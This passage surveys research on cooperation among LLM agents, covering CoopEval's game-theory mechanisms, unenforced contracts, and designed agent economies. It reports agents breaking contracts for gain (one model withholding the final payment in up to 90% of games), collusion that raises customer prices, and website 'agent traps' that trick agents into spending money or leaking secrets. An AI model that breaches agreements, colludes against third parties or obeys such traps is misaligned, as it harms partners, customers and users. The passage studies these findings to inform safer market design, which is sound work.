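*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses a deliberately simple model to show how cooperation among misaligned agents can itself be dangerous. The agents in the model try to increase their own numbers. If they work separately, the population grows only when each agent is capable enough. If they collaborate, the group becomes more capable as it gets bigger, so a small population dies out while a larger one grows, even though the individual agents are the same. Ecologists call this kind of threshold a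 strong Allee effect, and it also occurs in animals that survive better in large groups.

Crawley and Tanaka conclude that tests on a few agents can't show that a large population is safe, and they recommend adding agents gradually under controlled conditions. Anyone hoping to align agents through cooperation would need to do the same, because cooperation can also disappear as groups grow, as it did in Willis and colleagues' common-pool simulations.

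## Rules supplied from outside: contracts, mediators, reputation and agent markets

Masumori and Ikegami, like Softmax, expect cooperation to grow out of agents' own interactions. The main alternative is for people to set rules that make cooperation advantageous, whatever the agents want. *CoopEval* compares four ways of doing this by having the same models play the same games under each.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers ran both with and without reasoning. They instructed each agent to maximise its own points. The agents played four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a pricing game that rewards undercutting, and a trust game in which one player decides how much to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns.

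In this prisoner's dilemma, two agents that cooperate get 2 points each, and two that defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. An agent therefore gains 1 point by defecting, whatever the other does.

### Four mechanisms

Under repetition, the same agents keep meeting, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and can see what happened in the last three rounds. An agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other agent 2, so the reciprocity condition is met when the chance of another round is at least 50%, as it is here.

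Under the reputation mechanism, agents change partners every round, and each sees its new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners, and of their partners in turn. In principle, this lets an agent tell a free-rider from an agent that defected to punish one.

Mediation lets an agent delegate its move to a program whose plan is public. A good plan is to cooperate if both agents delegate and, if only one does, to defect on its behalf. When B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating on its own. When B acts for itself, A does as well by delegating as by defecting, so delegating never leaves A worse off. If the mediator always cooperated, B could exploit A's delegation by acting for itself and defecting to get 3.

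Contracting attaches payments to actions. Suppose A and B sign a binding contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2 points.

| A's move | B's move | A's points without the contract | A's points with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 |

With the contract, A gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does. The contract reverses A's best choice without adding any points to the game, and if both agents cooperate, neither pays. Any payment above 1 point would also make cooperating the best choice, because an agent gains only 1 point by defecting without the contract. The contract works even if the agents don't expect to meet again.

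In the experiment, the agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves:

1. Each agent proposed a mediator or a contract.
2. Each agent marked the proposals it approved of, and the program selected the one with the most approvals, choosing at random if there was a tie.
3. If the winner was a contract, each agent decided whether to sign. The contract took effect only if everyone signed.
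4. The agents played the game under the winning proposal.

### How much each mechanism helped

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, but GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. The table gives average points across all four games, scaled so that 0 is the score if everyone defects and 1 is the score if everyone cooperates.

| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Fuller reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
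|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
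| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

These scores are earnings, so a model can score above 1 if other agents pay it under a contract. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score for contracts comes mostly from the public-goods game, where it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected. Its results in that game varied widely, but they show that a contract can raise a group's total while leaving one signatory worse off.

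The number of players also mattered. Repetition achieved 77% of the possible gain in the two-player prisoner's dilemma but only 33% in the three-player public-goods game, while contracts achieved 84% and 88% respectively. A contract can charge the defector alone, which retaliation in a group can't do.

### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

The researchers prove that all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium, but they don't prove that agents will reach it. The proof doesn't rule out worse equilibria. For example, if every agent defects and rejects every contract, no single agent can do better by changing its own behaviour.

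The mechanisms differ in how much an agent has to work out. With a good contract, it only has to compare two numbers. Under reputation, it has to interpret a partner's history, predict the partner's next move and consider how future partners will judge its own. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde, who co-led the study, calls this "strategic legibility" and offers it as one possible explanation. It fits the agents' stated reasoning, which mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of cases under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism. The fuller records also lowered earnings, although in theory they should have helped.

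Agents in games with reputation records didn't reward good conduct either. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records, average earnings fell from 1.54 to 1.32 points as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, even though a good record should be more useful when agents can expect more rounds.

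Voting gave mediation and contracts another advantage, because one well-designed proposal could help everyone. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Weaker models could benefit from a contract they might not have been able to write. They did less well with mediators, because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a good one. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best move but still chose a move at random to "stay unpredictable".

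Tewolde warns that another version of reputation might do better, particularly one that gave agents a shared norm for judging records. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* studies a version in which agents write open-ended messages about each other's conduct. Unlike a bare score, these messages can explain why an agent defected.

Whether selection favours cooperative agents depends on the rules they play under. Selection strongly favoured cooperation under repetition, mediation and contracts. Without a mechanism it had the opposite effect, cutting the average score from 0.07 to 0.02, mainly by removing GPT-4o.

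Some cues can increase cooperation without changing any payoff. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave agents a score for how similar their partner was to them. Cooperation generally rose with the score, though the effect varied drastically between models and was hard to achieve with more than two players. Tewolde reports that it hardly mattered whether the score came from a meaningful or an arbitrary test. An operator could exploit that by inventing a high score.

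### Contracts that nobody enforces

In *CoopEval*, a program collected every payment automatically. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested what agents do when nothing forces them to keep a contract. Over 11 weeks, a supplier delivered meals and a customer paid for them in alternating weeks. Each agent's partner was a program that kept its side of the contract for as long as the agent did.

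The agents broke the contract without provocation in between 16% of games, for Gemini 3.6 Flash as a supplier, and 90%, for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer. GPT-5.6 Sol typically waited for the last delivery and then withheld the final payment, which earned it about 6% more than a program that honoured the contract. Evolutionary theory predicts this kind of last-round breach when both sides know which round is the last. Breaches remained common when the contracts were easy to fulfil, so difficulty doesn't explain them.

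Telling agents not to break the contract first, or telling them they would deal with the same partner again, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. It also lowered their earnings, and their earnings as suppliers fell well below the honest program's. An operator who cares only about profit would therefore have a reason to leave those sentences out.

Automatic enforcement works better, but it requires precise terms. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two agents cross a board of coloured tiles, and each needs chips that the other holds. Without a contract, they broke 32% of their promises to pay for each other's moves. When code enforced an agreed contract, their combined score rose from 77% of the maximum to 89%.

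When another model interpreted a contract written in ordinary language, both agents reached the goal in 46% of games on boards where both needed help. They did so in 61% of games without a contract and 79% with a coded one. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many tiles as the coded ones, but agents often treated a vague agreement as sufficient and turned down the further trades they needed.

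Wyse and colleagues also varied the agents' bargaining power. When only one agent needed help, coded contracts over tiles raised the weaker agent's score by 68% and left the stronger one's about the same. Contracts over points were often very unequal, and in 39% of these cases only one side received anything.

### An economy built for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach from single games to whole markets. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another, and describes such economies along two dimensions.

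Agent economies can differ in origin and permeability. An agent economy can emerge as companies deploy agents for their own purposes, or people can design one deliberately. Permeability is how easily events inside the agent economy affect the human economy, and the reverse. In the most permeable case, agents trade in existing markets with ordinary money. A completely sealed market could be used for safe experiments, but it would have little practical value because nothing useful could leave it. A separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, would fall in between.

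Tomašev and colleagues expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default. Limiting its permeability is itself a collective-action problem, because permeability depends on what everyone does and no company or government can limit it alone.

Their main proposal for sharing resources comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user gets the same amount of agent currency, and the users' agents bid for computing power, data or priority in a queue. The result is fair if it passes the "envy test", meaning that no user would rather have what another user ended up with, including any unspent currency. Suppose two users start with 100 credits each. One pays 60 for a night of computing and has 40 left, and the other pays 50 for a dataset and has 50 left. The auction passes the test if neither would rather have the other's purchase and remaining credits.

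Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets don't make the agents equally good at bidding, and people without an agent have no say. Current agents also may not suit such markets. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated classic experiments on double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both make offers. Agents approached the equilibrium price more slowly than people or never reached it, and they allocated goods less efficiently.

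Rules that work for people can also fail for agents. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) examines markets where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as with car repairs. Letting buyers verify what they received makes such markets much more efficient for people, but it didn't for agents. Agent markets were by far the most efficient when the sellers had been given some concern for others.

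A fast, permeable economy would carry wider risks. Tomašev and colleagues draw a comparison with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden stock market collapse. They also warn that richer users could buy better negotiators and use the profits to extend their lead, that "agent traps" on websites could trick agents into spending money or revealing secrets, and that agents could displace many workers. They recommend starting with small trials, such as managing a university campus's electricity. Researchers can also test markets in simulation. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated market for studying how agents that represent shoppers and businesses can be manipulated.

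### Designed rules and ecological alignment

A designed market is a form of ecological alignment in the sense that it leaves an agent's goals alone and changes which behaviour is rewarded. Masumori and Ikegami hope that survival pressure will make agents adapt to society by themselves, whereas Tomašev and colleagues give people and institutions the job of keeping the rules up to date. Somebody has to make sure good conduct stays rewarded in either case, so the designed version is the more complete proposal.

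Many systems combine designed and emergent rules. In *CoopEval*, people supplied the voting procedure and enforcement, and agents wrote the terms. Even when rules evolve, someone has to decide what counts as success. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) compares evolved rules with a set based on Anthropic's principles and another that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt.

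Rules that agents make themselves can deal with problems no designer foresaw, as the mailboxes did in the July 2026 incident, but they may lack penalties and may protect only the group. Designers can add penalties and protect outsiders if they know what to protect.

Neither approach necessarily makes the agents themselves more cooperative. The same models that cooperated under *CoopEval*'s contracts defected without them, so there is little reason to expect their cooperation to continue without the rules. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats market design as one of four layers of protection, along with making each agent safe, monitoring the agents and regulating them.

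### Agents and people outside the agreement

A market's rules bind only the agents that use it. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests giving agents digital credentials that regulators could revoke, and possibly banning trade with unregistered agents. Automated overseers would freeze suspicious transactions and pass the hardest cases to people. The threat of exclusion is serious for an agent that needs the market, but weak when a group can get what it needs elsewhere, as the agents in the July incident did through their message board.

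Equal budgets could also be exploited, because one person could register a thousand agents and claim a thousand shares. Tomašev and colleagues would require proof that each account belongs to a different person. They consider several ways to provide it, including iris scans and networks in which people vouch for each other, so protecting the agent market could mean collecting sensitive information about its human users.

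Better enforcement can also make harmful cooperation more stable. In the vending contest, a binding contract with a large enough fine would have kept GPT-5.6 Sol from undercutting its partners, and customers would have paid more. *CoopEval* warns about such collusion, and Tewolde lists it as an open problem. Tewolde also proposes "mechanism cards", which would document a mechanism's guarantees and any safety failures testers had observed.

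An enforcer could refuse to uphold contracts that harm others, as courts generally do with price-fixing agreements. It would first have to recognise the harm, which may not be obvious from the terms. The people affected could point it out if they had a say in which contracts took effect, but in *CoopEval* only the players could vote.
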